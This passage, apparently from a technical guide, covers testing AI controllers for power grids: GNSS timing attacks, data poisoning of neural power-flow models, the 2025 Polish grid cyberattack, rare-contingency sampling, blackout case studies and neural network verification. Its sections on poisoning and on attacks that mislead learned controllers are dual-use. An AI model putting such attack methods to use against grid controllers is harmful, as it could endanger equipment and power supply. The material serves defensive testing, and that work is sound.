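An attacker who imitates the satellite signals that set the clocks of phasor measurement units can change the measured phase angle without changing the electricity itself. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026) studies a generator that has separated from the grid. A controller keeps the two in phase across an open breaker so that operators can reconnect them at any moment. On a 50-hertz grid, if the clocks on the two sides disagree by 0.56 ms, the controller can hold the generator 10 degrees out of phase while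 reporting no difference. Closing the breaker then could damage equipment.

Operators can audit the clocks against an independent time source, and Provan and Zhu calculate how often they need to. An attack is hard to spot when normal operation could plausibly have produced the same readings, for instance after a slight change in grid frequency. Operators could space audits up to 8.4 times further apart by weighing the evidence from all the monitors together than by checking each monitor separately. However, the calculation assumes a detection test designed for the particular attack and requires only a 50% chance of detection. Provan and Zhu leave a detector for unknown attacks to future work.

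False timestamps also matter for the slower 118-bus controller, because its operating domain uses timestamps to exclude data more than 90 seconds old. Testers can give old measurements new timestamps and check whether the controller or a second clock detects the change.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning alters a controller's training data. Unlike false measurements, which do harm only while they last, poisoned data affect every decision until developers retrain the controller on clean data.

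*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) tests data poisoning on neural networks that replace the optimal power flow calculation for a 200-bus grid. The researchers altered the demand figures in the training data and compared three designs. One is penalised during training for breaking the grid's limits, another corrects its answers afterwards, and the third can only produce answers within the limits. After poisoning, the first two broke limits. The third did not, but the answers from all three moved well away from the cheapest solution.

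The attack was severe because the attacker knew the training data and roughly how the networks were built, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. Agah and colleagues considered such changes hard to notice because most of their input values were very small, but a control room would probably notice a 75% change in a city's demand. The results are more useful for comparing the designs than for estimating the size of the damage.

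If a controller is trained in a simulator, an attacker could also tamper with the grid model. The effect may resemble that of the wrong line data in the study by Hoppe and colleagues, where nobody intended harm. Testers can train one copy of the controller on clean data and others with, say, 1% and 5% of the records altered, then run the whole test plan on each. If a copy trained on altered data passes the ordinary tests but does harm in the situations the alteration targeted, testers cannot rely on those tests to catch poisoning. Developers then have to depend on records of where each dataset came from and who changed it.

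### The attacks in Poland

These threat models can be checked against a confirmed attack in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant during cold weather and snowstorms. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident response teams, found that the farms lost communication with the distribution operators, who could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating and the grid remained stable. The attackers' access might have let them disrupt generation, but losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

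The attackers also struck a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. They stopped industrial controllers there, which shut down a steam turbine, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and the company at first blamed the contractors' engineers. The company's staff began restoring equipment while the attackers were still in the network.

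These events support some assumptions in the research and weaken others. The attackers reached equipment that carries out commands, so testers shouldn't leave out false commands because they assume this equipment is well protected. The attackers also hit dozens of sites on the same day, while the learned program in the INESC TEC study could blank out or inflate at most three values at a time. They spent about a week exploring the smaller plant's network and stole operational information from the larger plant, so an attacker could plausibly know the grid well. The events provide no evidence that attackers can query or copy an AI controller.

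The biggest difference is that the Polish attackers destroyed equipment, whereas the studies assume small, careful changes to data. In the attack on the farms, a controller would have suddenly lost data from 30 places. If the 118-bus controller lost data from 30 of its substations, it would be missing about a quarter of its readings, and its operating domain would require it to stop. But an attacker may want to make the controller stop at a moment they choose. Testers should therefore cut off data from 30 substations during heavy congestion and measure how well operators manage afterwards. They should also restore the data while part of it is still false, to see whether the controller resumes too early.

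Attackers have also manipulated what operators saw on control displays in several sectors, causing disruption and financial losses, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and other US agencies. The advisory confirms that false data is a practical threat, but it does not show that anyone has tuned such data to mislead a learned controller.

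### Whether the AI adds to the danger

Someone with this much access could do harm without any AI. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine directly, and an intruder who can open breakers doesn't need to trick a controller into opening them. The utility might therefore do more good by spending money on keeping intruders out than on making controllers robust.

The objection holds for attackers who already control the equipment they want to misuse. It is weaker for those who can change measurements but not send commands, or who control only a few minor sites. Losing 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid, but false readings from 30 such sites could lead an automatic controller to switch lines at substations the attacker never reached. Testing can show whether a particular estimator and controller would allow this. The commands would also look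 legitimate, which could delay the investigation.

Human operators and conventional software can also act on false data, so the useful measure is the additional harm the AI controller causes under the same attack. Suppose testers run 500 attack scenarios on the 118-bus grid. Doing nothing leads to an overload in 20 of them, the existing rules in 35 and the AI controller in 60. Replacing the existing rules with the controller would therefore cause overloads in 25 more scenarios. If the controller had also led to overloads in 35, the utility would still have a data security problem, but the AI would not have made it worse in these scenarios.

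Human approval protects less against manipulated data than against ordinary mistakes, because an operator who sees the same false data as the controller will often find its proposal sensible. The 90% catch rate required of operators in the running example therefore needs to be measured separately for manipulated data, in simulator sessions where the screens show the falsified values.

### Scoring an attack test

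If a controller does no harm in 30,000 randomly drawn trials, testers can conclude with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. They can't conclude the same from 30,000 failed attempts by an attack program, because a real attacker doesn't pick attacks at random.

Testers can report the smallest change that caused harm under each threat model. For example, they might find that a 4% change in readings from 30 substations causes an overload, while an intruder at one substation needs a 9% change. A better search could find a smaller harmful change, so these figures are upper limits on the controller's true margin. The report should state how many attempts the search made and what the attacker knew. The search should include at least one attack program that learns from its failed attempts.

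The team has to set the pass mark before it starts searching for attacks. For the 118-bus controller, it could require that no attack within the agreed threat models causes a blackout that the existing rules would have avoided, and that the controller causes no more overloads than those rules. Developers may then retrain the controller on the attacks that succeeded, but the team has to run a new search on the retrained version because the old attacks are now in its training data. The team should also restrict access to the detailed results, because a list of the controller's weak points would help an attacker.

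## Testing rare and combined contingencies

The tests described so far mostly introduce one problem at a time, such as a missing line, a late message, a faulty meter or a false reading. Large blackouts usually involve several such problems at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 186 lines has 186 possible single outages, 17,205 double outages and 1,055,240 triple outages. These counts apply to one pattern of load and generation, with every meter working.

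*Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2018) reports that one calculation in the power-flow program of the French operator RTE takes about 0.3 seconds. At that speed, checking one grid state takes 56 seconds for all single outages, 86 minutes for all double outages and 3.7 days for all triple outages. Checking the triple outages for every five-minute state of a single day would take almost three years of computing. Testers therefore have to sample, and they need to know what they can conclude from a sample.

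### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in each test run with probability *r*. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a controller completes n independent simulated weeks without a blackout, the 95% upper confidence bound on its weekly blackout probability is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. The final test of the AI4RealNet challenge had 208 simulated weeks. A controller that completed all of them would have an upper bound of 1.4%, so it could still black out the grid about once every 16 months.

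Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 weeks takes about 30,000 simulated weeks without a failure, or some 577 years. The requirement rises to about 47,000 weeks if there is one failure and to 63,000 if there are two.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. The running example's limit for automatic action is one harmful action in 10,000, and at ten actions a day, 30,000 actions take only about eight years. But actions on the same afternoon are not independent, because a controller with the wrong topology may get every action wrong until somebody corrects the data.

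A test that allows no failures will also reject many good controllers. A controller with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. A team that expects its controller to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows a few failures, and set the number of runs and allowed failures in advance.

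The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the scenarios occur as often in the test as on the real grid. Suppose testers get 208 runs by simulating 52 weeks of weather four times each, with different random outages. If the weather mostly determines the result, they have closer to 52 independent runs, and the bound is nearly 6%.

Errors in the simulator's scenario distribution are hard to notice from test results. Suppose storms disconnect two lines at once in 2% of real weeks, and the controller fails in half of those weeks. These storms then cause a failure in 1% of real weeks, but if the simulator never produces them, no number of simulated runs will reveal the problem. The same is true of anything else the simulator leaves out, such as data centres that disconnect during a fault.

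### Screening outages before simulating them

Contingency screening uses a fast, approximate calculation to rank outages by danger, so that testers can spend their slow simulations on the worst ones. Donnot and colleagues made an early test of this idea with a neural network on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network to predict the flow on every line after an outage. Each line has its own set of units in the network, which the software switches off when that line is out.
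2. Measure the network's usual error for each line on separate data.
3. Use the predicted flow and the usual error to score how likely each line is to exceed its rating. An outage's score is the score of its worst line, and single outages get extra weight because they are more common.
4. Simulate the outages accurately, starting from the highest score.

Donnot and colleagues set the line ratings so that the share of dangerous single outages would be close to what French operators experience. In their simulations, 1.75% of single outages and 4.22% of double outages overloaded at least one line. That is about 3 single and 726 double outages for an average grid state.

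Risk here is the sum of the probabilities of all dangerous outages. The table shows the results for 25 new grid states, assuming that operators remove the risk of every dangerous outage they find.

| Order of simulation | Risk left after 186 simulations | Simulations needed to match the N-1 check |
|---|---|---|
| All single outages first (the N-1 check) | 59% | 186 |
| Network trained on single outages only | 58% | About 3 |
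| Network trained on single and double outages | 46% | About 3 |
| Perfect ranking | 44% | About 3 |

More than half of the risk remained after a complete N-1 check, because dangerous double outages are individually unlikely but very numerous. An average state has only about three dangerous single outages, so any method that ranks those first will match the N-1 check after three simulations instead of 186. The 46% is the more useful result. It is close to the best possible with 186 simulations, since even a perfect ranking would need more than 700 to reach every dangerous pair.

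These percentages assume that lines fail independently and equally often. Each line fails with probability 0.0054, so both lines in a given pair fail with probability 0.0054², or about 0.000029. If two lines share a row of towers and 5% of the failures of one also take out the other, the probability for that pair is 0.00027, about nine times as high. Donnot and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities vary with the length of the lines, the distance between them and the weather. They also leave out triple outages.

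Screening finds dangerous outages, but testers can estimate their combined probability only if they know how likely each outage is and can put an upper bound on the risk from outages they didn't simulate. Screening also doesn't test the controller, so testers still need to run the controller through the dangerous outages in a closed-loop test.

### Following a cascade

An overload after a double outage may disappear within minutes or grow into a blackout. Donnot and colleagues counted both as equally bad because simulating full cascades was too expensive for them, even on this small grid. Testers can now save the effort for the outages that screening has flagged. A basic cascade simulation repeats the same few steps:

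1. Remove the failed elements and recalculate flows, voltages and frequency.
2. Disconnect every line, transformer, generator and load whose protection would act under those conditions.
3. Let the controller act, but only once its data would have arrived and its next run would have finished.
4. Stop when nothing more trips, and record how much demand has lost its supply.

The second step needs the real protection settings, because a simulator that trips lines only for overload will miss cascades that spread through voltage problems. The third step prevents the common error of assuming that the controller can always respond during a cascade. A controller that acts every five minutes may not act at all during a 90-second cascade, in which case it can help only through what it did beforehand.

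### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling generates rare conditions more often than they occur, then corrects the results for the oversampling. Testers know the exact correction because they choose the sampling rule themselves, whereas in off-policy evaluation an analyst has to infer how likely the operators' decisions were.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* on the real grid and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight *w* = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). With *F* = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

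r̂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ.

Suppose two lines fail together at peak demand in one of every 1,000 real weeks. Testers run the 118-bus controller for 2,000 simulated weeks and include this double outage in half of them. Each of these 1,000 weeks has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary week has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The controller fails in 40 of the double-outage weeks and in none of the ordinary ones. The estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.00004, or one failure in 25,000 weeks. Plain random sampling would need about a million weeks to produce 40 failures.

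The usual error calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 5 failures per 100,000 weeks. That range is misleading because it covers only the kind of failure the test has already found. A thousand ordinary weeks without a failure still leave an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in ordinary weeks, which is 75 times the overall estimate. A single failure in an ordinary week would have added 1.998/2,000, or about one in 1,000, to that estimate.

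Importance sampling has therefore estimated only how often the controller fails because of double outages at peak demand. Testers still need to test the controller on many ordinary weeks, or have a good reason to believe that it does not fail in them. They should also report the largest weight among the failed runs, since one failure with a large weight can determine the estimate.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

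Splitting suits failures that build up gradually. Testers divide the path to a blackout into levels. Whenever a simulation run reaches a new level, they copy it and continue each copy with different random events.

For example, the first level could be a line loaded above its rating, the second the loss of two further lines, and the third a blackout. Of 1,000 simulated weeks, 100 reach the first level. Testers start 1,000 new runs from those 100 states, and 50 of them reach the second level. They start another 1,000 runs from those 50 states, and 20 end in a blackout. The estimated probability of a blackout in a week is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. This method takes 3,000 runs, many of them shorter than a week, while direct simulation would need about 200,000 weeks to produce 20 blackouts.

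To copy a simulation partway through, the simulator must be able to save and restore its whole state, including the controller's memory and any messages still in transit. Each copy also needs its own random events from that point on. If the weather and demand are fixed in advance and no further random outage occurs, all copies of a state will end the same way. Because many copies come from a few states, testers should repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

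The method's weak point is how its levels are defined. If they are based on line loading, the method copies only runs in which lines become heavily loaded, so it will rarely produce a blackout that develops while lines are lightly loaded.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, uses a search program to choose the disturbances. At each step, the program can trip a line, freeze a meter or delay a message. It gets a large reward if the controller fails and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely disturbances. After many attempts, it tends towards the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

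Suppose a meter has a one in 100 chance of freezing, each line has a one in 1,000 chance of tripping, and these events are independent. The controller fails if the meter freezes and one particular line trips, which has a probability of one in 100,000. It also fails if three particular lines trip, which has a probability of one in a billion. The search should report the more likely sequence, because engineers need to fix that one first. The learned attack program in the INESC TEC study, by contrast, was not trained to favor likely disturbances over unlikely ones.

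A probability of one in 100,000 for a single failure sequence can't serve as the controller's failure rate, because thousands of other sequences may also lead to failure. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because a longer or better search might have found one.

| Method | What testers get | Does it estimate a failure probability? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A failure rate, or an upper bound if nothing fails | Yes | Rare conditions hardly appear |
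| Contingency screening | A ranked list of dangerous outages | Only with reliable outage probabilities and a limit on the unchecked risk | The fast model gives a dangerous outage a low rank |
| Importance sampling | A weighted failure rate | Yes | Failures occur where the test seldom looks |
| Splitting | A product of step-by-step probabilities | Yes | The levels miss a different path to failure |
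| Adaptive stress testing | Likely sequences that end in failure | No | An unsuccessful search looks like proof of safety |

A team can start with screening and stress testing to learn where the controller fails, then use the results to choose the sampling rule or the levels. The team must estimate the failure probability from new runs, because reusing the runs that exposed a weak point will overstate how often it causes failures.

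### Grouping failures by cause

A long test can produce thousands of failures, many of which may have the same cause. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected 39,635 failures of three controllers on Grid2Op's 118-substation grid. Each controller ran 1,662 simulated weeks ten times with different random events. The first controller did nothing, the second switched substations when a line passed 95% of its limit, and the third also looked for a better overall topology once the highest line loading passed 85%.

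The team described each failure by 13 numbers, such as how many lines were out and how many substations differed from their starting arrangement. The numbers fell into sets, and all but one set came from the last step before the collapse, compared where necessary with the start of the week. A clustering program then sorted the failures into five groups.

| Most distinctive feature | Do nothing | Switching at 95% | Switching from 85% |
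|---|---|---|---|
| Many changed substations | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 (61%) | 6,676 (58%) |
| Lower consumption | 4,345 (26%) | 2,239 (19%) | 2,508 (22%) |
| Disconnected lines | 9,225 (56%) | 1,360 (12%) | 1,424 (12%) |
| Much higher generator output | 178 (1%) | 121 (1%) | 106 (1%) |
| Higher flows on lines | 1,153 (7%) | 784 (7%) | 752 (7%) |
| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

The two active controllers greatly reduced the failures with disconnected lines, but they still failed in about 70% of their runs. Most of those failures came after they had changed many substations. Runs in that group also lasted longest, with a median of 496 steps, which gave the controllers more time to change substations, so the clusters don't show whether the switching caused the collapse. To find out, testers would have to restore the original topology shortly before the collapse and run the same events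 again.

In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of all failures, the simulated attacker had disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22. Lehna and colleagues say failure is then certain, because the only nearby generator has to supply the loads over lines that then overload, and the simulator doesn't let the controller cut demand. For a tester, these failures are a single finding about the grid and the permitted actions, and removing that line from the attack list would improve all three scores with no change to the controllers.

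Lehna and colleagues also trained a program to warn of failures 5, 15 or 25 minutes ahead. It was 87% accurate at distinguishing states that preceded a failure from those that did not, on data with equal numbers of each. States that precede a failure are much rarer in normal operation, so most warnings would be false, as with Dziho's bus classifier.

Testers can find which conditions caused a failure by repeating the failed run with one condition removed at a time. If a run fails with a missing line, a frozen meter and high demand, they repeat it three times, leaving out a different condition each time. If the controller passes all three repeats, the failure needs all three conditions, and tests that combined only one or two of them would have missed it.

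### Two ordinary losses, minutes apart

A blackout in the Czech Republic began with two events that operators routinely plan for separately. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, a broken wire tripped a 400,000-volt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly. The overloads grew, a 220,000-volt line disconnected, and the two remaining connections to the area tripped, isolating it from the rest of the grid. Automatic load shedding could not prevent a blackout there.

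An N-1 sweep would not include this sequence because it never has both elements out at once. The 17,205 double outages in the study by Donnot and colleagues would not include it either, because they involve only lines. If the same grid had 50 generators, testers would have another 9,300 pairs of one line and one generator to consider.

Planners distinguish a simultaneous double loss (N-2) from a second loss after operators have had time to adjust (N-1-1). The Czech case falls between the two. A controller that runs every five minutes may not yet have responded to the first loss when the second occurs, or its redispatch may be half complete. Testers should therefore vary the gap between losses, for instance from zero to 20 minutes, instead of testing only the N-2 and N-1-1 cases.

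### The 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes the sequence of events. At 14:14, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without the operators noticing. The state estimator of the regional coordinator, MISO, gave no usable result for most of the afternoon because it lacked information about line outages and an engineer forgot to switch its automatic runs back on.

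Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345,000-volt lines in Ohio sagged into trees and tripped while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings. Their power moved to smaller lines, which also began to trip. Another major line tripped at 16:06, and the cascade then spread across the region in about seven minutes.

The task force calculated that, just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of the first line, so an N-1 sweep would have passed then. A new sweep after the first line tripped would have shown that another loss could cause overloads, and the operators would have had almost half an hour before the second line tripped. But running that sweep required a working estimator and somebody who knew that the first line was out.

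FirstEnergy's records from before the August 2003 blackout could have included similar individual failures, such as a line touching a tree or a program crashing, but not this combination of them. The standard Grid2Op rule would not produce the combination either, because it disconnects lines for overload, and the three FirstEnergy lines tripped below their ratings.

For the 118-bus controller, testers can recreate the main features of that afternoon by stopping the state estimator, silencing the alarms and tripping three lines about 20 minutes apart, while each is loaded below its rating. The controller should stop once its data are more than 90 seconds old, and its warning has to reach the operator without passing through the failed alarm software. In a second version, the estimator keeps sending its last result with new timestamps, so the controller has to detect the stale data from other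 evidence.

### The April 2025 Iberian blackout

The official investigation into the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, found many interacting factors and no single cause. The blackout was the first in continental Europe in which rising voltage disconnected one generator after another.

Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, a presentation of the investigators' factual report, describes typical spring output from wind and solar plants before the blackout and voltages within their permitted range. One generating unit in Andalusia was unavailable, but the Spanish operator concluded from security assessments that morning that it did not need to replace the unit for the rest of the day. The trade site Digital Substation reports that operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure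 throughout the morning.

Two episodes of power swings followed, at 12:03 and 12:19. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also spread less power over more lines. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power instead of consuming it, which raises the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) therefore identifies the direct cause of the blackout as an overlooked interaction between the swings and voltage control.

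Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the two accounts by Gouverneur and Power Magazine give the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by about 208 MW |
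| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 MW, although the 400,000-volt side is at only 417,900 volts |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France trip |
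| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

The emergency plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when frequency is low, and Bialek explains that this raises the voltage again by reducing the flow on lines. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators did not have time to connect the rest, which they had to do by hand.

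An N-1 sweep would have missed this blackout. It could have included the loss of the Granada transformer, but a steady-state calculation normally leaves all other plants connected and finds a slightly higher voltage. The danger came from protection that disconnected the next plants, some of it set to trip at a lower voltage than required. Testing more line outages would not have helped, because the operators had just put lines back into service.

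An offline dataset of five-minute records would have missed almost all of the 28 April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, because the grid looks normal at 12:30 and has no power at 12:35. Labels based on official incident criteria would not have marked the warning signs either. The earlier swings did not violate any of the criteria. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog that reproduces part of the panel's report, states that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, while a formal violation requires over 30 seconds.

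Older records might still have given a warning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes persistent high voltages in Spain that repeatedly exceeded limits, and frequent disconnections of plants and customers. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. Both companies have power plants on the Spanish grid, so they had an interest in how it described the operator's voltage control. If the description is right, the older records contained early signs of the weakness, though not the cascade itself.

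Even the investigators lacked some data. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), some plant owners had no fault records, and distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW. The panel could not explain every disconnection, but its simulations showed that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. A sufficiently detailed dynamic model can therefore represent the main mechanism, but to build one before the event, engineers would have had to suspect the protection settings.

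The case matters for congestion controllers because the operators' actions would have looked good by the usual measures. Reconnecting lines lowers line loading, so a controller with a reward based on loading would learn to do it. A splitting test with levels based on line loading would have discarded the runs that were heading for this blackout. An automatic controller could also switch faster than the operators, who made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning by EPRI's count. EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace security tools that run every 5 or 10 minutes.

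Testers can start the 118-bus controller at midday in spring, with high solar output, lightly loaded lines and voltages just below 105% of nominal. They then create a power swing and, after the controller responds, cut solar output by several hundred megawatts within a minute. The simulator needs the plants' actual reactive power rules and protection settings. Testers should repeat the run with some of those protection settings slightly below their official values, because the equipment may be set differently.

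### A fault matrix for the running example

A fault matrix lists the conditions testers want to combine and a few levels for each. The example below uses invented levels for the 118-bus controller.

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Topology (6) | All lines in service; two planned outages; two planned outages and one unplanned; one split substation; three split substations; one new line |
| Age of data (4) | 10, 40, 80 or 150 seconds |
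| Sensors (5) | All working; one critical measurement frozen; a shared scaling error; five silent substations; no state estimator |
| Attack (3) | None; false readings from one substation; false readings from 30 substations |
| Season (4) | Winter evening; spring midday; summer afternoon; autumn night |

There are 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. If a simulated week takes five minutes to compute, one processor can run them all in five days, so a team testing only in simulation has little reason to leave any out. Tests with real equipment or human operators are much slower, so they have to use a smaller selection.

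Pairwise coverage is a common way to choose a subset of runs from the test matrix. It requires every pair of levels from two different conditions to appear in at least one run, such as a split substation with a frozen meter, or a winter evening with 80-second-old data. The matrix has 191 such pairs, and each run covers ten of them. The six topologies and five sensor states form 30 pairs, and each run can include only one of these, so at least 30 runs are needed. Thirty are enough if the other conditions are arranged suitably.

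Those 30 runs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. The matrix has 818 combinations of three conditions, and 30 runs cover at most 300 of them, or 37%. The main features of the 2003 blackout, for example, are three missing lines, no state estimator and a summer afternoon. The 30 runs include the first two together exactly once, and that run has a one in four chance of being set in summer if the seasons are assigned at random. Covering all 818 combinations takes at least 120 runs.

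The controller should stop when its data is 150 seconds old or it has no state estimator, so a run with either condition does not test how it handles the split substation or the false readings. Without those two levels, 864 combinations remain, and a pairwise selection from them needs at least 24 runs. Testers should make that selection separately and use other runs to check that the controller stops when it should.

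The matrix also leaves out the order of events, so runs with the same faults in a different order count as the same combination. If a meter freezes before a line trips, the controller keeps receiving the old flow, whereas if the meter freezes after the trip, its reading is correct until the flow changes. Testers should therefore draw the start time of each fault at random and repeat the combinations that came closest to a limit.

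Testers cannot use the 3/*n* rule to infer a failure rate of at most 0.2% from 1,440 clean runs, because the test matrix gives the same weight to an ordinary spring day and to a day with false readings from 30 substations. For accidental faults, they can reweight the runs if they know how often each combination occurs, but no such frequency exists for attacks.

Adding more runs does not test a condition that is missing from the matrix. The Iberian blackout depended on how solar plants handled reactive power and on the voltage at which their protection acted, and neither is in the table above. Adding both as factors with two levels each would raise the total to 5,760 combinations, though a pairwise selection could stay close to 30 runs. Engineers who know the grid's protection and its past disturbances should review the list of conditions before testing starts and after each unexplained trip.

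## Formal proof and runtime safeguards

Testing can miss harmful inputs that lie between the tested cases, however many cases are run. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated set, such as every level of demand between 60% and 100% of the maximum. But it covers only the property that engineers chose to prove, and only for their model of the grid. Runtime safeguards check each action shortly before it reaches the grid, so they need to cover only the current situation.

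### Bounding a neural network's output

Take a tiny network that reads the transfer to the city in the three-line grid and orders redispatch. Let *x* be the number of megawatts by which the transfer exceeds the N-1 limit of 525 MW. The network has two neurons, and each outputs zero if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 50), order = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

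Engineers want to prove that the order is never negative, since a negative order would raise the transfer. The proof should hold for every transfer between 500 and 600 MW, so *x* runs from −25 to 75.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. *h*₁ lies between 0 and 75 and *h*₂ lies between 0 and 25, so the order lies between −25 and 75 MW. This range is correct but too wide, because it combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, two values that never occur together.

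A tighter method encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. On this range, *h*₁ is at most 0.75*x* + 18.75, and *h*₂ is at least 0.75(*x* − 50). Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels *x*, so the order is at most 56.25 MW. The same method gives a lower bound of −6.25 MW. A family of programs called CROWN does this for networks with many layers and adjusts the slopes to get the narrowest range.

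The last step splits the inputs at *x* = 50, where the second neuron switches on. Below 50, *h*₂ is zero and the order lies between 0 and 50 MW. Above 50, the order is *x* − (*x* − 50), which is always 50 MW. This proves the order is never negative. In a large network, each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of pieces, so the program often runs out of time and returns "unknown".

The proof doesn't show that the network does its job. At 600 MW it orders 50 MW of redispatch when the grid needs 75.

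*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) was an early study of exact worst cases for neural networks that imitate optimal power flow. The networks did well on average, but their worst constraint violations were substantial. In 18 of 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between predicted generation and demand.

Exact methods are too slow for large networks. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the CROWN tools on grids of 57 to 793 buses and reports the first complete verification of all operating limits at that scale. Verifying a limit here means proving how far the neural network could violate it, so a verified network may still violate the limit. The table shows results for a neural network that predicts the voltage at each of the 793 buses, trained with and without a penalty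 on its worst case.

| Violation of voltage limits, as a share of nominal voltage | Ordinary training | Worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in 5,000 test cases | 1% | 5% |
| Proven upper bound | 5,300% | 35% |

The true worst case for the penalised network lies between 5% and 35%. The ordinary network did better on the test cases, but its proven bound is too loose to be useful. On the 57-bus grid, the team proved that the penalised network never predicts a line overload.

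These proofs concern the voltages the network predicts, which may differ from the actual voltages on the grid. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised network's voltages match the active demand at individual buses to only about 85% on average.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that screening neural networks by their worst case takes a lot of computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. The objection has some merit, because the worst input may never occur in operation. But an operator can accept a network with a bad worst case only if another safeguard would catch the failure.

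### From a single output to a closed loop

A controller's commands change the state of the grid, which determines the controller's next input. Engineers can analyze this feedback loop by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state the grid could be in after each step.

Suppose demand shifts the transfer by up to 10 MW either way between steps, and each order takes full effect within one step. If the transfer starts between 500 and 600 MW, the two-neuron network brings it to between 500 and 550 MW, and the shift in demand widens this range to 490 to 560 MW. After another step the range is 480 to 535 MW, and the upper end then stays at 535 MW. The transfer can therefore exceed the N-1 limit by at most 10 MW from the second step on. This assumes that power plants can change their output by 50 MW in five minutes, the fastest rate in the running example.

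For a real grid, the exact set is too complicated, so programs calculate a simpler shape that contains it. If that shape stays within the limits, the grid is safe under the stated assumptions, but if it crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applies this method to a safety filter, software that adjusts the reference signals sent to generators. The paper certifies two cases, both with a 2% rise in demand and a 1% forecast error. In a four-generator system, the generator voltages stay within 5% of nominal for 1.5 seconds. In the 39-bus model of New England, all ten generators stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal frequency for 2.5 seconds. The 39-bus calculation took about eight minutes, but a 140-bus model was too large to prepare in a practical amount of time.

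These certificates are weak evidence that the filter itself works. The calculation assumes either that the filter does nothing or that it may send any command within its limits. A certificate therefore shows that the disturbance was harmless either without the filter's help or regardless of what the filter did. The filter matters more in larger disturbances, where the guarantee no longer holds because the generators cannot respond strongly enough. When Albustami and colleagues simulated a 20% rise in demand on the 39-bus grid, voltage collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With the filter, the grid did not collapse, but voltages still violated the limit.

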